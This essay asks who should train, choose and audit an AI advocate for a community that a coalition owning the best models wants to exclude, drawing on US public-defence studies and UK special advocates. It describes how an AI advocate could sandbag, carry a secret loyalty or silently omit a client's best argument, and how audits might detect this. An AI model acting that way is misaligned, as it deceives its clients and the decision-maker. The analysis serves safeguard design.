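# Who should supply an AI advocate when the side seeking exclusion owns the best models

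## Why it matters who supplies an AI advocate

An AI advocate is an AI system that argues a case for a person or group to whoever will rule on it. One could be used in a dispute over whose values should shape what humanity, or whatever succeeds it, does in the long run with the resources within its reach. Suppose a powerful coalition judges some value system abhorrent and wants to deny its holders any share in that choice, but promises them an AI advocate to give them a fair hearing. If the coalition also controls the most capable AI, it is the obvious supplier of the advocate, even though it wants the advocate to lose.

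The excluding party is the coalition, government or company that wants to deny a value system a share or a voice. The challenged community is the people who hold that value system. The decision-maker hears both sides and rules on the exclusion. A supplied advocate is an AI advocate that the excluding party has trained or provided.

### Sharing out the future, and refusing a share

The idea that rival groups could divide the future by agreement grows out of a simpler one, moral trade. *Moral Trade*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2015), describes exchanges that are possible only because the two sides disagree about morality. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, while her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks that animals do not matter morally. They agree that she will give 1 percent of her income to the poor if he gives up meat.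 For a small sacrifice, Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for a cause he cares about, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. Both think the deal makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's mind.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply this idea to dividing up galaxies in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Suppose most people want a future that is good by common-sense standards, while a smaller group wants the greatest possible total wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and each would get close to the best future by its own standard. The gains depend on the groups wanting different things. Two groups that both wanted as many resources as possible, for incompatible uses, would gain little from trading.

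MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe how such a settlement could fail. Power might end up with so few people that most value systems have no one to represent them. Or a majority might ban things that it cares little about but a minority prizes. Some exclusion could be reasonable, though. In one of their examples, Alice, who does not care about animals, threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob, who does, hands over resources. A coalition might want to exclude people who make such threats, along with anyone whose idea of a good future includes tormenting somebody.

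But people in power have found many creeds abhorrent. Mary I of England had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass; a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics and outlawed the Mass. Exclusion also weakens the case for moral trade. Ord concedes that a trade is sure to improve the world only by the standards of those who make it, and that outsiders may find the result worse. He thinks such harms are very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views take part, but that condition isn't met when a community is excluded.

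The losers of most political fights get another chance, but in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill gives reasons to think this might change after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He imagines a dominant power that writes a constitution, trains an AGI to enforce it, and builds its police and military machines to obey it. The power stores copies of the AGI in many places and occasionally reloads the original to check that later versions have kept its goals. If the constitution excluded some community, the AGI could enforce that exclusion indefinitely.

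Space settlement could also make an early decision permanent. If star systems prove much easier to defend than to seize, the first allocation of them could last indefinitely, whether it came about by grabbing, by auction or through a well-meant but mistaken procedure. Temporary control can also become permanent in stages, since a government secure for ten years can use them to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill adds that the world might commit to a few minimal moral norms and find that they develop into something much more thorough. Denying a particular creed any share could plausibly be one of those early norms.

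All this depends on AGI arriving and on somebody using it to hold power, and MacAskill calls lasting effects of this kind reasonably likely, not certain. But even a modest chance that the effects will be permanent makes a wrong ruling far worse than an ordinary miscarriage of justice, which a later court can at least try to correct.

### Why a decision-maker needs partisans

A decision-maker could, in principle, investigate without advocates. The classic argument against this comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, Fuller (1978) argues that adjudication is distinctive because the affected party takes part in the decision by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. He rejects the view that the judge is the essence of adjudication, and that it therefore hardly matters whether the parties argue well, argue badly or invite a throw of the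 dice. On Fuller's view, a hearing in which one side's advocate secretly works for the other lacks the participation that makes it a hearing, even though it still has a judge.

Fuller's practical point is that a judge working alone tends to settle on an answer too soon. The judge has to build the best case for each side in turn and then weigh them, but a familiar pattern tends to appear early, and the judge labels the case accordingly. The label begins as a working guess to direct the inquiry and becomes a conclusion without anyone noticing. The judge then pays more attention to evidence that fits the label than to evidence that doesn't. Two committed advocates keep the question open longer because each has a reason to resist the other's label. The danger is greatest when the label is ready-made, as "abhorrent" is.

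Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested a claim related to his, about lawyers rather than the judge. They had 104 first-year law students act as lawyers in an invented stabbing case in which the issue was self-defence. The students bought facts from the experimenters, at a rising price, and chose which ones to pass on. The experimenters told half of the students to win for a client and the other half to help the judge reach a fair decision. They also controlled how many of the facts favoured each side.

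Partisans searched harder than neutral students only when the early evidence ran against them. With a quarter of the facts in their favour, they bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for the neutral students. Partisanship changed the balance of the evidence that reached the judge, but did not raise the number of different facts. When the evidence was evenly split, it reached the judge evenly split if both sides had partisans, but 60–40 in one side's favour if only that side had one. The gap was widest for a party with only a quarter of the evidence in its favour. Against a partisan opponent, that party had about 36 percent of the evidence that reached the judge if its own lawyer was also a partisan, and 12 percent if its lawyer was neutral.

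The experiment used students working on one simple case, and it measured what reached the judge, not whether the judge decided correctly. Lind and colleagues also point out that if the evidence is lopsided because the truth is lopsided, a partisan for the weaker side disguises that. Still, a challenged community is very likely to start as the weaker side. The neutral students were honest, so an advocate that quietly held back would presumably leave its client with less than 12 percent.

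Some states have gone further and used defence lawyers to help the prosecution. In *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, the legal ethicist Monroe Freedman describes the trial of the Gang of Four, the Chinese leaders who fell from power after Mao's death. Mao's widow, Jiang Qing, asked for a lawyer who would assert her innocence. Her counsel, Ma Rongjie, said this was impossible. The defence lawyers did not investigate, object to any questions, cross-examine any prosecution witnesses, call any witnesses of their own or meet their clients. Ma considered this unnecessary because, in his view, the police and prosecutors had already discarded the false evidence.

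An excluding party that believes in its own case has reasons to avoid this. Freedman quotes Fuller on the value of maintaining a sound "procedure by which society visits its condemnation on an erring member", and gives an example of vigorous opposition improving the accusers' evidence. In one American community, defence lawyers kept pointing out that drug prosecutions rested on the word of a single officer. After four acquittals, the police began to use hidden transmitters and marked money.

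### Weights, fine-tuning and access

How an excluding party could weaken an AI advocate depends on how these systems work. A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a short program that uses them to turn one text into another. During training, the developer runs the model on enormous amounts of text, and later on scored tasks, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the result. Nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand. Researchers can extract some information from the finished weights, but they cannot yet determine everything a model is disposed to do.

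Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. It costs far less than the original training. A company might use it to teach a model the style of legal briefs. The same technique can teach a model to write flat, dutiful prose for clients from a particular community and to write well for everybody else. AI researchers use the word sandbagging for deliberately doing worse than one can while appearing to try. A secret loyalty is a broader fault, in which a model has been trained to favour one person or group while appearing neutral.

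Most people use the strongest models through a company's servers and have no access to the weights. The company can add instructions that the user does not see, switch to a different version of the model overnight, record every question, or cut the user off. A community that prepares its defence this way may be showing its drafts to its opponent. An outside examiner with the same access can carry out only a black-box audit, which means asking the model questions and inferring how it works from the answers.

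Anyone with the hardware can download an open-weight model, run it privately and alter it. That deals with the hidden instructions and the record-keeping, but not with the training. A fault that the developer trained into the weights comes with the download, and developers often don't release their training data. The best model a community can get may also be weaker than the excluding party's best, a difference called the capability gap.

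A model may do badly on a task because it lacks the skill, because the examiner prompted it poorly, or because it is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Ability is hard to measure because these causes can look identical from outside. Methods of getting a model to show its full ability are called elicitation, and they range from giving better instructions to fine-tuning the model on the task.

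### Training, choosing and auditing

Somebody has to train the advocate, somebody has to choose it, and somebody ought to audit it before the hearing. The side seeking exclusion could do any one of these jobs without doing the others.

Training gives the deepest control over a model. The trainer chooses the texts it learns from, which determines whether it learns from the community's own thinkers or only from their critics. The trainer can also deliberately train the model to sandbag or give it a secret loyalty. Even without such a plan, a trainer can weaken the advocate, because a model trained to treat certain views as repugnant may argue for them poorly.

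Whoever chooses the advocate can weaken a community's case without tampering with a model. Suppose five honest developers each offer a sound model. A chooser who has tried all five on practice cases knows which one makes the weakest case for this particular community, and can appoint it. That model would pass inspection because it is sound. The chooser can usually also decide which version runs and how much computing time it gets, and these can determine how good the arguments are.

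The auditor decides which tests to run, what counts as passing and what the public gets to read. If the excluding party controls the audit, it can certify a weak advocate or disqualify a strong one. Disqualifying a strong one may be more useful to it, because "we found it unreliable" is easy to say in public. An auditor who reads the advocate's working drafts also learns the community's case in advance. Even an honest auditor can restrain a hostile trainer only to the extent that its tests can find the fault.

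### The argument that nobody sees

Ma Rongjie's clients could at least see that he was doing nothing. A supplied AI advocate could deliberately lose a case while appearing to mount a full defence, and its client might not notice.

An excluding party might want to shut out a religious community because of one practice. The community has ten good arguments on its side. Nine are modest, such as its long history and peaceful record. The tenth is that the community has offered to give up the practice, so a narrow ban would meet the objection and full exclusion is unnecessary. The advocate files a polished brief that includes the nine modest arguments but omits the tenth.

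In an example with invented numbers, the decision-maker initially gives the community a 20 percent chance of being in the right, or odds of 1 to 4. The advocate makes nine modest arguments, each of which multiplies the odds by 1.1, but omits a tenth that would multiply them by 4. The nine arguments raise the chance to about 37 percent, and the community loses. With the tenth, the chance would have been about 70 percent.

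The decision-maker can examine each of the nine arguments and will find them sound. A missing argument is harder to catch than a bad one because there is nothing on the page to examine, and a brief with nine good points looks like the work of a diligent advocate. The opposing side may well know the tenth argument but has no reason to mention it. Members of the community might notice the gap if they see the brief in time and could have thought of the argument themselves. The more the advocate's ability exceeds theirs, the less likely it is that they could have.

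Ord found a similar difficulty in moral trade. Victoria can check whether Paul is eating meat but not whether he would have given it up anyway, and Ord thinks contract law can't help with that. Judging an advocate's quality is difficult for the same reason, because it depends on what a loyal advocate of equal ability would have written, and nobody has that brief. Detection methods therefore tend to create something to compare. In a paired test, for instance, an examiner gives a model the same task repeatedly, changes only which group the task is for, and compares the quality of the results.

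No published scheme appears to say who should train, choose and audit an AI advocate for people whom the owner of the best AI wants to exclude. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a similar problem, majorities that ban what minorities value, but they propose neither a hearing nor an advocate for the losing side. Nobody can test an answer in the real setting either, because no one is dividing up galaxies yet.

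The problem has older forms, however. Governments pay the lawyers who defend the people they prosecute, security services decide who may see the evidence against a suspect, and factories hire their own inspectors. In each case, a party with a stake in the outcome supplies, picks or vets someone who is supposed to be independent of it. These cases show how people behave when the stakes are real, but the advocates are human. Experiments on language models study AI advocates under artificial stakes, and can show whether a trainer can hide a fault and whether an auditor can find it.

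## Publicly funded defence lawyers and a Texas trial of client choice

Publicly funded defence lawyers are the closest everyday parallel to a supplied advocate, and American governments have paid for them long enough for researchers to measure how their clients fare.

### Keeping the defender apart from the state

The duty to pay for defence lawyers comes from *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), in which the Supreme Court held that people facing felony charges in state courts have a right to a lawyer even if they cannot afford one. The Court later extended the right to minor charges that result in a jail sentence. It never said how states should find or pay these lawyers. Some places employ salaried public defenders, others have judges appoint private lawyers whom the county pays, and many large counties do both.

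*Polk County v. Dodson* (1981) concerned whether such a lawyer is an agent of the state. Russell Dodson was appealing a robbery conviction in Iowa, and his lawyer, Martha Shepard, was a full-time county employee. She decided the appeal was frivolous and asked to withdraw. The state's supreme court granted her request and dismissed the appeal. Dodson then sued her under a civil rights law that covers people who act with state authority.

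The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him. It reasoned that once the county assigned Shepard to the case, she was his lawyer just as if he had hired her, except for who paid her. A public defender's job is to oppose the state, so it is hard to see that work as an exercise of state power. Her professional code forbade her to let whoever paid her direct her judgement, and the Constitution required the state to respect her independence.

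The justices presumed this independence without checking it, because Dodson had offered no evidence that the county tried to control its defenders. They also conceded that state decisions may determine a defender's caseload and the quality of her law library. A county can therefore leave a defender too little time to find an argument, even though it is not allowed to order her to drop one.

In *Tower v. Glover* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that clients can sue a public defender who conspires with state officials to deprive them of their rights. Such a conspiracy is roughly the human version of an AI's secret loyalty, and the right to sue helps only clients who find out about it.

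Lawyers' organisations have tried to secure the independence that the courts presume public defenders have. The American Bar Association's *ABA Ten Principles of a Public Defense Delivery System* (2023) makes independence its first principle. It recommends that a nonpartisan board oversee public defenders and that judges have no more authority over them than over lawyers whom clients hire themselves. The association also wants defenders to have resources on a par with prosecutors' and limits on workloads. *Concerning Public Defender Selection*, a 2018 resolution by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, is stricter about who picks the chief defender and would give serving judges, prosecutors and police officers no part in the decision.

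The federal courts fall short of these recommendations. Federal judges approve, and can cut, the bills of the private lawyers they appoint, and they rule on requests for money to hire investigators and experts. In 2017, after a two-year review of the federal system, a committee chaired by Judge Kathleen Cardone concluded that this control damaged the defence. It recommended that Congress create an independent commission to run the system instead. Judges are not prosecutors, but they have budgets to keep and crowded calendars to clear, and a vigorous defence takes more money and court time.

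### Strickland, an audit after the verdict

If a publicly funded lawyer does a poor job, the client's main remedy is to challenge the conviction under *Strickland v. Washington* (1984). The client has to prove both that the lawyer's work fell below an objective standard of reasonableness and that it did harm, which generally means a reasonable probability that competent work would have produced a different result.

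Defendants seldom succeed, partly because courts allow lawyers a wide range of tactics, so work that is merely thin will usually pass. Proving harm is even harder, because it means reconstructing a trial that never took place. Justice Thurgood Marshall predicted this problem in his dissent, noting that a reviewing court works from the written record, which may lack evidence of the harm precisely because the lawyer was incompetent. If a supplied AI advocate left out its client's best argument, the same gap in the record would make the harm hard to prove.

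Successful claims of ineffective assistance can involve flagrant failures. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012), a study of murder cases in Philadelphia, reviewed forty of the city's death penalty cases in which courts had found appointed lawyers ineffective. In one, the lawyer had never met his client before the trial and could remember only one telephone call, which lasted less than half an hour.

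A lawyer can also harm a client before any trial begins. In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the defence lawyer never told his client that prosecutors had offered a ninety-day sentence, and the client was sentenced to three years. The Supreme Court held that the right to effective counsel also covers plea bargaining. An advocate for a challenged community could similarly fail to pass on an offer to settle for a narrower ban.

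The auditor may not be independent either. Stephen Bright of the Southern Center for Human Rights told a Senate committee in 2001 that when a client complains about an appointed lawyer, the judge who appointed that lawyer decides the claim. That judge has then done two of the three jobs, choosing the advocate and auditing the result.

### Every fifth murder case in Philadelphia

*Strickland* deals with one lawyer at a time. To measure how much the method of supplying lawyers matters, researchers need to compare many similar cases. They usually can't, because clients and lawyers choose each other, and a lawyer with good results may have had easy cases.

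Philadelphia's system for assigning lawyers happened to avoid this problem. From April 1993, a court clerk kept a log of murder defendants who could not afford a lawyer and sent every fifth one to the Defender Association of Philadelphia, a non-profit organisation of salaried public defenders. Judges took turns picking private lawyers for the other four. Because the rotation ignored the facts of each case, the two groups of defendants should have been alike on average, and they were on most of the characteristics that Anderson and Heaton could check. Their study covers 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

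Many of these defendants later changed lawyers because of conflicts of interest or because they found the money to hire their own. By the formal arraignment, an early court hearing, 59.2 percent of those first assigned to public defenders had one, compared with 15.5 percent of those first assigned to appointed lawyers. Comparing defendants by the lawyer they ended up with would have brought back the old problem, so Anderson and Heaton compared them by their first assignment, which was as good as random, and then scaled up the difference to account for the switching.

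Of the defendants first sent to appointed lawyers, 26.2 percent received life sentences, compared with 19.5 percent of those first sent to public defenders, a gap of 6.7 percentage points. But the first assignment changed who represented the defendant in only about 44 percent of cases (59.2 minus 15.5). Dividing 6.7 by 0.44 gives an estimate that having a public defender lowered the chance of a life sentence by about 15 points. Adjusting for factors such as age, criminal record and the other charges raises the estimate to 16 points, a 62 percent reduction.

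| Outcome | Average for those first sent to appointed lawyers | Estimated effect of having a public defender |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | No clear difference |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 11 points lower |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 16 points lower |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 2.6 years shorter |
| Pleaded guilty to at least some charges | 28.1% | 21 points higher |

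The murder conviction result is the weakest of these because it is no longer statistically significant after a standard correction for testing many outcomes at once. The results for life sentences and time in prison remain significant after the correction. Death sentences were too rare to support any conclusion.

Clients of public defenders were just as likely to be convicted of something as clients of appointed lawyers. The most likely reading of the table is that the public defenders persuaded more clients to plead guilty to something less than murder. Clients of appointed lawyers went to trial more often and gave up the shorter sentence that a plea could have brought.

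To find out why, Anderson and Heaton interviewed twenty judges, public defenders and appointed lawyers. Pay was much of the reason. An appointed lawyer received a flat $2,000 to prepare a murder case that went to trial, and up to $400 for each day in court. Extra preparation earned nothing, while five days of trial could pay as much as all the work beforehand. Lawyers in federal death penalty trials spent an average of 1,889 hours per case. Two Philadelphia lawyers who worked those hours would have made just over $2 an hour.

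The appointed lawyers also depended on judges in ways that the public defenders did not. They needed a judge's permission to hire an expert or an investigator, and during the study period judges sometimes refused. They also relied on judges for their next appointment, which gave them a reason not to be slow or expensive. Judges had historically handed out appointments as political favours. Most interviewees thought this had become much less common, though one described a judge who reappointed a hopeless lawyer after a colleague warned against it.

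Finally, appointed lawyers mostly worked alone, while the Defender Association put two lawyers on every murder case and made investigators and social workers available to them. One appointed lawyer described "defense lawyer syndrome", in which a lawyer comes to believe that the defence is much stronger than it is. A second lawyer on the case can correct that. The public defenders also spent far more time winning their clients' trust, which they would need if they recommended a guilty plea, whereas one appointed lawyer told the researchers that time with the client was overrated.

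Anderson had worked for another unit of the Defender Association until 2004, so there is reason for some caution about his and Heaton's interpretation of the interviews. This matters less for the numbers, which rest on the clerk's rotation. An earlier study by the economist Radha Iyengar found that public defenders in federal courts got sentences about 16 percent shorter than appointed lawyers did, compared with 31 percent in Philadelphia. The smaller gap fits the explanation about flat fees, since federal courts pay appointed lawyers by the hour, but the federal cases were also far less serious.

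Public money paid for both groups of Philadelphia lawyers, but on different terms, and that difference was enough to produce a large gap between them without anyone asking a lawyer to lose. Hardly any individual client could have used this finding, because a weakness that is obvious across three thousand cases can be impossible to prove in any one of them. Anderson and Heaton think the finding could support a *Strickland* claim but would be unlikely to decide one, since some appointed lawyers do excellent work and a court has to judge the particular lawyer.

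Philadelphia raised its fees for death penalty cases sharply in 2012, but low pay persists elsewhere. In 2024 a Pennsylvania lawyer wrote in the magazine For the Defense that a $750 cap on fees came to about $15 an hour, before rent and staff. A national study the lawyer cites found that a felony drug case takes 57 hours to defend properly. The federal system pays much better, but it ran out of money in July 2025. The private lawyers it had appointed had to wait for their fees until at least October, when the new financial year began, while prosecutions continued without a comparable interruption.

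### Letting defendants choose in Comal County

American law protects a defendant's choice of lawyer more firmly than the lawyer's quality, but only for defendants who can pay. In *United States v. Gonzalez-Lopez* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a man's conviction had to be overturned because the trial court had wrongly refused him the lawyer he wanted to hire. He did not have to show that the replacement was worse. The Court added that defendants who need a publicly funded lawyer have no right to choose one.

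Comal County, Texas, which lies between Austin and San Antonio, decided to let poor defendants choose their publicly funded lawyers. Poor defendants in England and Scotland could already do so, but no American court had tried it. The Justice Management Institute, a non-profit that works with courts, evaluated the first year and published its report in 2017.

Judges in the county had assigned private lawyers in rotation. From February 2015, defendants could stay with the rotation or name up to three lawyers, in order of preference, from a list the judges had approved for charges as serious as theirs. A binder listed each lawyer's law school, year of qualification, recent caseload, languages and any public discipline. It gave no trial results or telephone numbers, because the local lawyers who advised on the scheme thought hardly any of their colleagues would agree to an interview. The scheme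 did not cover death penalty cases or sexual offences against children.

The plan gave defendants up to 48 hours to choose a lawyer. Court and jail staff found this unworkable, and people in custody got about 15 minutes with the binder. Jailers worried that somebody would use the binder as a weapon, according to the ABA Journal's *Texas county experiments with allowing indigent clients to choose their own lawyers* (2018). Even so, 798 of 1,104 defendants, or 72 percent, chose their own lawyer.

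The scheme caused little disruption. Cases took a median of 210 days whether or not the defendant had chosen the lawyer. Costs per case rose sharply in the first year, apparently because of one long and expensive trial, and fell back in the next.

It is much less clear whether defendants got a better defence. The evaluators surveyed 187 people, but 119 of them had gone through the courts before the scheme began. Three-quarters of the other 68 had chosen their lawyer, so the main comparison is between about 51 people who chose and 136 who did not, most of them from before the scheme. About 70 percent of the people surveyed during the scheme faced felony charges, compared with 47 percent of those surveyed before it. The scheme also did not assign the option at random, so people who chose their lawyer may have differed from people who left the choice to the court.

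These problems undermine the report's most striking result. The Justice Management Institute found that defendants who chose their lawyer were 2.96 times more likely than others to plead guilty to a lesser charge rather than go to trial. The underlying shares were 7 percent and 0.8 percent, which in groups of this size means about three people compared with one.

Defendants who chose their lawyers were also convicted at trial more often, in 16 percent of cases compared with 7 percent for those who didn't choose, and nobody in the sample won an acquittal. The evaluators interpret the extra trials as a sign of zeal. But in Philadelphia, the lawyers who went to trial more often prepared less, and their clients served longer. A trial rate can't show whether a lawyer is fighting hard or has failed to get a good plea offer, so an auditor who wanted to certify an advocate could pick the interpretation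 that supported certification.

The clients' opinions were mixed. Among those who chose their lawyer, 47 percent met the lawyer within a week of arrest, compared with just under a quarter of the others. Overall satisfaction was almost identical, at 55 and 54 percent. Clients who chose were less likely to think their lawyer had explained the case clearly. The report is inconsistent about whether clients thought their lawyer worked hard for them, with no difference between the groups in one chapter and a significant difference in another.

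Judges were more enthusiastic. Most saw improvement, and those who gave details described better-prepared, more assertive lawyers. One had noticed more requests for money to hire investigators. Another said that lawyers had previously "wanted to impress the judge and not their clients". Supporters of client choice had hoped for this change in incentives, since lawyers who want more work have to please whoever assigns it. But judges often did not know which defendants had chosen their lawyers, and 15 of the 22 lawyers interviewed said they treated all their appointed clients alike.

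Over about eight months in 2015, the court logged 18 complaints from defendants about lawyers they had chosen and 41 about lawyers from the rotation, even though most new clients were choosing. But some of the 41 may have concerned cases from before anyone had a choice, and people may be slower to complain about a lawyer they picked themselves.

### Can clients recognise a good lawyer?

The main objection to client choice is that defendants don't know enough law to judge a lawyer, and that a judge who watches lawyers at work every day would choose better for them. The same objection would apply, perhaps with more force, to a challenged community picking an AI advocate more capable than any of its members.

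Defendants in Comal County who chose their lawyer said they went mainly by reputation, followed by years of experience, recommendations from family and friends, and whether the lawyer had represented them before. They did not try to assess legal skill directly. Two lawyers took 44 percent of all assignments in the first month, and two to five took about a third in most later months. The evaluators found no sign in the assignments that people were just picking names from the front of an alphabetical binder, as some court staff suspected.

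Insiders thought the defendants had chosen well. Norman Lefstein, a law professor who helped to design the scheme, told the ABA Journal that the early favourites were lawyers he had heard were very good or had seen perform very well. A judge told the evaluators that the most competent lawyers were now appearing in court more often, and that the lawyers who worried the judges were appearing much less often. Lefstein had an interest in the scheme's success, and nobody independently measured the lawyers' ability. Still, his account and the judge's agree, and they are evidence against the claim that uninformed clients will choose badly.

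The defendants could rely on word of mouth, though, in a county of about 129,000 people where the lawyers the evaluators interviewed had been taking appointed cases for a median of eight years. The Justice Management Institute itself doubts that defendants in a big city would learn lawyers' reputations as easily. The judges had also removed the lawyers they considered unqualified, so even a careless choice was fairly safe. It therefore matters a great deal who draws up the list, as it does for Britain's special advocates, the lawyers who represent people in secret hearings. If the district attorney had drawn up the Comal list, the freedom to choose from it would have been worth little to defendants.

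The three busiest lawyers attracted so many clients that they had to take themselves off the list for a time. A popular AI model would not have this problem if somebody paid for enough computing power.

### Lawyers can refuse, and models can be retrained

Much of what protects a client from whoever pays the lawyer is outside the payer's control. A public defender who threw a case to please the county would risk her licence and a lawsuit. Many appointed lawyers also have private clients and can do without the county's work. Respected lawyers in Philadelphia refused murder appointments because of the pay. In *Polk County*, the Supreme Court relied on the rule that whoever pays a lawyer must not direct her judgement. That rule works because she can refuse and still practise law.

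Unlike a lawyer, a model has no licence or practice to fall back on. If it declines an instruction to leave out an argument, its owner can fine-tune it until it complies. A county can influence a lawyer only through fees, caseloads and appointments, which leave traces in public records. Anderson and Heaton could look up what Philadelphia paid for a murder defence, but outsiders have no similar access to what a developer rewarded during training.

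Models also share faults more widely than lawyers do. Comal County had 54 lawyers available, with different habits and weaknesses, and a client with a bad lawyer could ask for another. Philadelphia's public defenders worked in pairs so that one could catch the other's mistakes. Two copies of a model share every fault that its trainer put in, so the second would be a poor check on the first. A list of five advocates would offer little real choice if the excluding party had fine-tuned all five from the same model.

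The lessons about money apply more easily to AI advocates, which need computing time, research tools and perhaps specialist models to consult. If the excluding party had to approve each request, the advocate would be like the Philadelphia lawyer who had to ask a judge for an expert. The salaried defenders avoided this because they had their own budget for experts. A challenged community would want a similar budget, fixed before the hearing and comparable to what its opponent spends.

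Client choice applies in part to AI advocates. A lawyer's reputation builds up over years and belongs to one person, but developers replace their models every few months and can alter one without changing its name, so a community might choose a model for its record and get a different one. But a community could try several models on its own case before choosing, which Comal's defendants could not do with lawyers.

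Models would also make it easier to investigate *Strickland*'s hardest question, which is whether a better lawyer would have changed the result. A court cannot rerun a trial with a different lawyer, but an auditor can give the same case to several models hundreds of times and compare their arguments. This could produce in days the kind of comparison that required twelve years of murder cases in Philadelphia. But the auditor must have the exact version of the model that argued the case, so somebody other than the owner has to keep a copy.

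## Britain's special advocates and the Al-Libi incident of 2026

American public defenders can at least discuss the evidence with their clients. In some British cases the government relies on secret intelligence, and the person on the other side can't see it or attend the part of the hearing that deals with it. A special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer appointed by the government's own law officers, attends in that person's place.

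An excluding party might well ask for something similar. It could argue that disclosing its evidence against a community would endanger informants or reveal how to build a weapon that nobody should learn to build. The advocate would then see evidence that the community could not, and the community would have to take much of the advocate's work on trust.

### How a closed hearing works

Parliament introduced closed hearings for some immigration cases in 1997, and the Justice and Security Act 2013 made them available in civil cases in the higher courts. Before the 2013 Act, if the judge in an ordinary civil claim agreed that evidence was too sensitive to disclose, neither side could use it. Ministers said this forced them to settle claims they might have won.

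When the government wants to use secret evidence, it asks the court to allow a closed procedure and notifies the Attorney General, its chief legal adviser, who can appoint a special advocate. The special advocate first meets the excluded party and that party's ordinary lawyers, and can talk to them freely until the government hands over the secret evidence. After that, the special advocate needs permission to communicate with them, and the government sees most requests before they are approved.

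The special advocate next argues that the government should show the excluded party more of the evidence, and the judge decides how much. Finally, the judge hears the secret part of the case without the excluded party or its ordinary lawyers in the room. The judge may write two judgments, one of which the excluded party cannot read, and some people who lose never learn why.

A special advocate represents the excluded party's interests but takes no instructions from that party and is not responsible to it, as Chamberlain (2026) explains in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others*. Martin Chamberlain, now a High Court judge and formerly a special advocate, gave an example in a 2012 article (quoted by Angus McCullough, another special advocate, in the UK Human Rights Blog's *The Special Advocate*, 2023). If the state alleges that a man met a terrorist on a certain date, the special advocate cannot ask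 him whether he was there, so the court may never hear his alibi if he has one. Lord Bingham, one of Britain's most senior judges, compared the work to "taking blind shots at a hidden target".

Even so, closed hearings sometimes help the side they shut out. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge, reviewed the first five years of the 2013 Act in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). He concluded that the courts had decided cases they could not otherwise have tried, and that both sides had benefited. The campaign group CAAT beat the government in the Court of Appeal because the judges could consider secret evidence. Chamberlain, who was CAAT's barrister, also thought the claim would probably have failed without a closed hearing.

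### How excluded parties came to choose their advocates

A 2001 law allowed the government to detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely if human rights law prevented it from deporting them. Some detainees did not trust their special advocates, because the law officers who appointed the advocates also advised the ministers detaining them. In some early cases, including that of the cleric Abu Qatada, the detainee refused to engage with the system at all.

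In April 2005 a committee of MPs recommended that excluded parties should nominate their advocates from a list of security-cleared lawyers. The government agreed, and almost every excluded party has since chosen its own advocate. The MPs had also heard that special advocates needed more help, so in 2006 the government set up the Special Advocates' Support Office. Its staff deliver secret papers to the advocates, collect their written arguments and handle their correspondence. They work for the Government Legal Department, which also supplies the other side's lawyers.

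The UK Supreme Court considered this arrangement in *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), an employment case. Tariq's lawyers argued that the procedure was unfair partly because the support office shared premises and an employer with his opponent's lawyers. The court disagreed. Lord Mance thought the office was separate for all practical purposes, with an information barrier around it, and saw no reason to doubt that the barrier worked. He added that if a special advocate or a court suspected a gap in the barrier, the problem would come to light at once.

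The government kept some influence over the choice of advocate through what officials call a taint check, in which they assess whether a lawyer's earlier secret cases might lead to an accidental disclosure when the lawyer meets the new client. This risk is real, and Ouseley thought some check reasonable. But special advocates told him that the results seemed inconsistent, even capricious, that nobody gave reasons, and that they knew of no decision that officials had reversed. Even a routine check could take weeks.

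Ouseley recommended published guidance and brief reasons, and thought the check need not be automatic. In *Closed material procedure* (2024), the UK Government insists on a check for every appointment, even for a lawyer who has never been a special advocate, and says officials already have to give the support office reasons. One party to a closed hearing therefore vets its opponent's choice of lawyer, whereas prosecutors in Comal County had no veto over a defendant's choice.

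### Twenty-five advocates refuse new work

While the 2013 Act was going through Parliament, the government promised special advocates better training, more support and a searchable database of secret judgments. The database had stopped working by about the time the Act took effect. The courts later set up a paper library of the judgments in a part of the Royal Courts of Justice reserved for judges. When Ouseley visited, no special advocate, government lawyer or judge had used it.

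Government lawyers could sometimes find a useful precedent by searching their department's files or asking colleagues. Ouseley was not persuaded that this had given them a real advantage, because they had no working database either. He was more worried about staffing and facilities, especially in Northern Ireland, where special advocates had to read much of their material in rooms belonging to the police, the Ministry of Defence or the Northern Ireland Office.

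Ouseley also noticed that claims for damages tended to settle after the court had worked out what the government would have to disclose but before it disclosed anything. By then the special advocates knew how strong the secret evidence was. Yet the government routinely objected to their attending settlement talks, so claimants heard only the government's view of that evidence. He recommended letting special advocates attend. The government refused, partly because the talks usually take place in insecure venues and partly because it thought they dealt only with the open part of a case.

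Parliament had required the review as soon as practicable after June 2018, but ministers did not appoint Ouseley until February 2021. He finished within a year, and ministers took most of another year to publish his report. McCullough, who believes he is the longest-serving special advocate still in the role, stopped accepting new appointments in October 2023. Pay rates had not changed since 2001, but his main complaint was that poor support made an unfair procedure more unfair and harmed people who might never find out.

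On 15 April 2024, 25 special advocates told the Attorney General that they could not in good conscience take new cases until the government fixed the system. They made up most of those practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, according to McCullough's *Secret Justice* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2024). They kept their existing cases.

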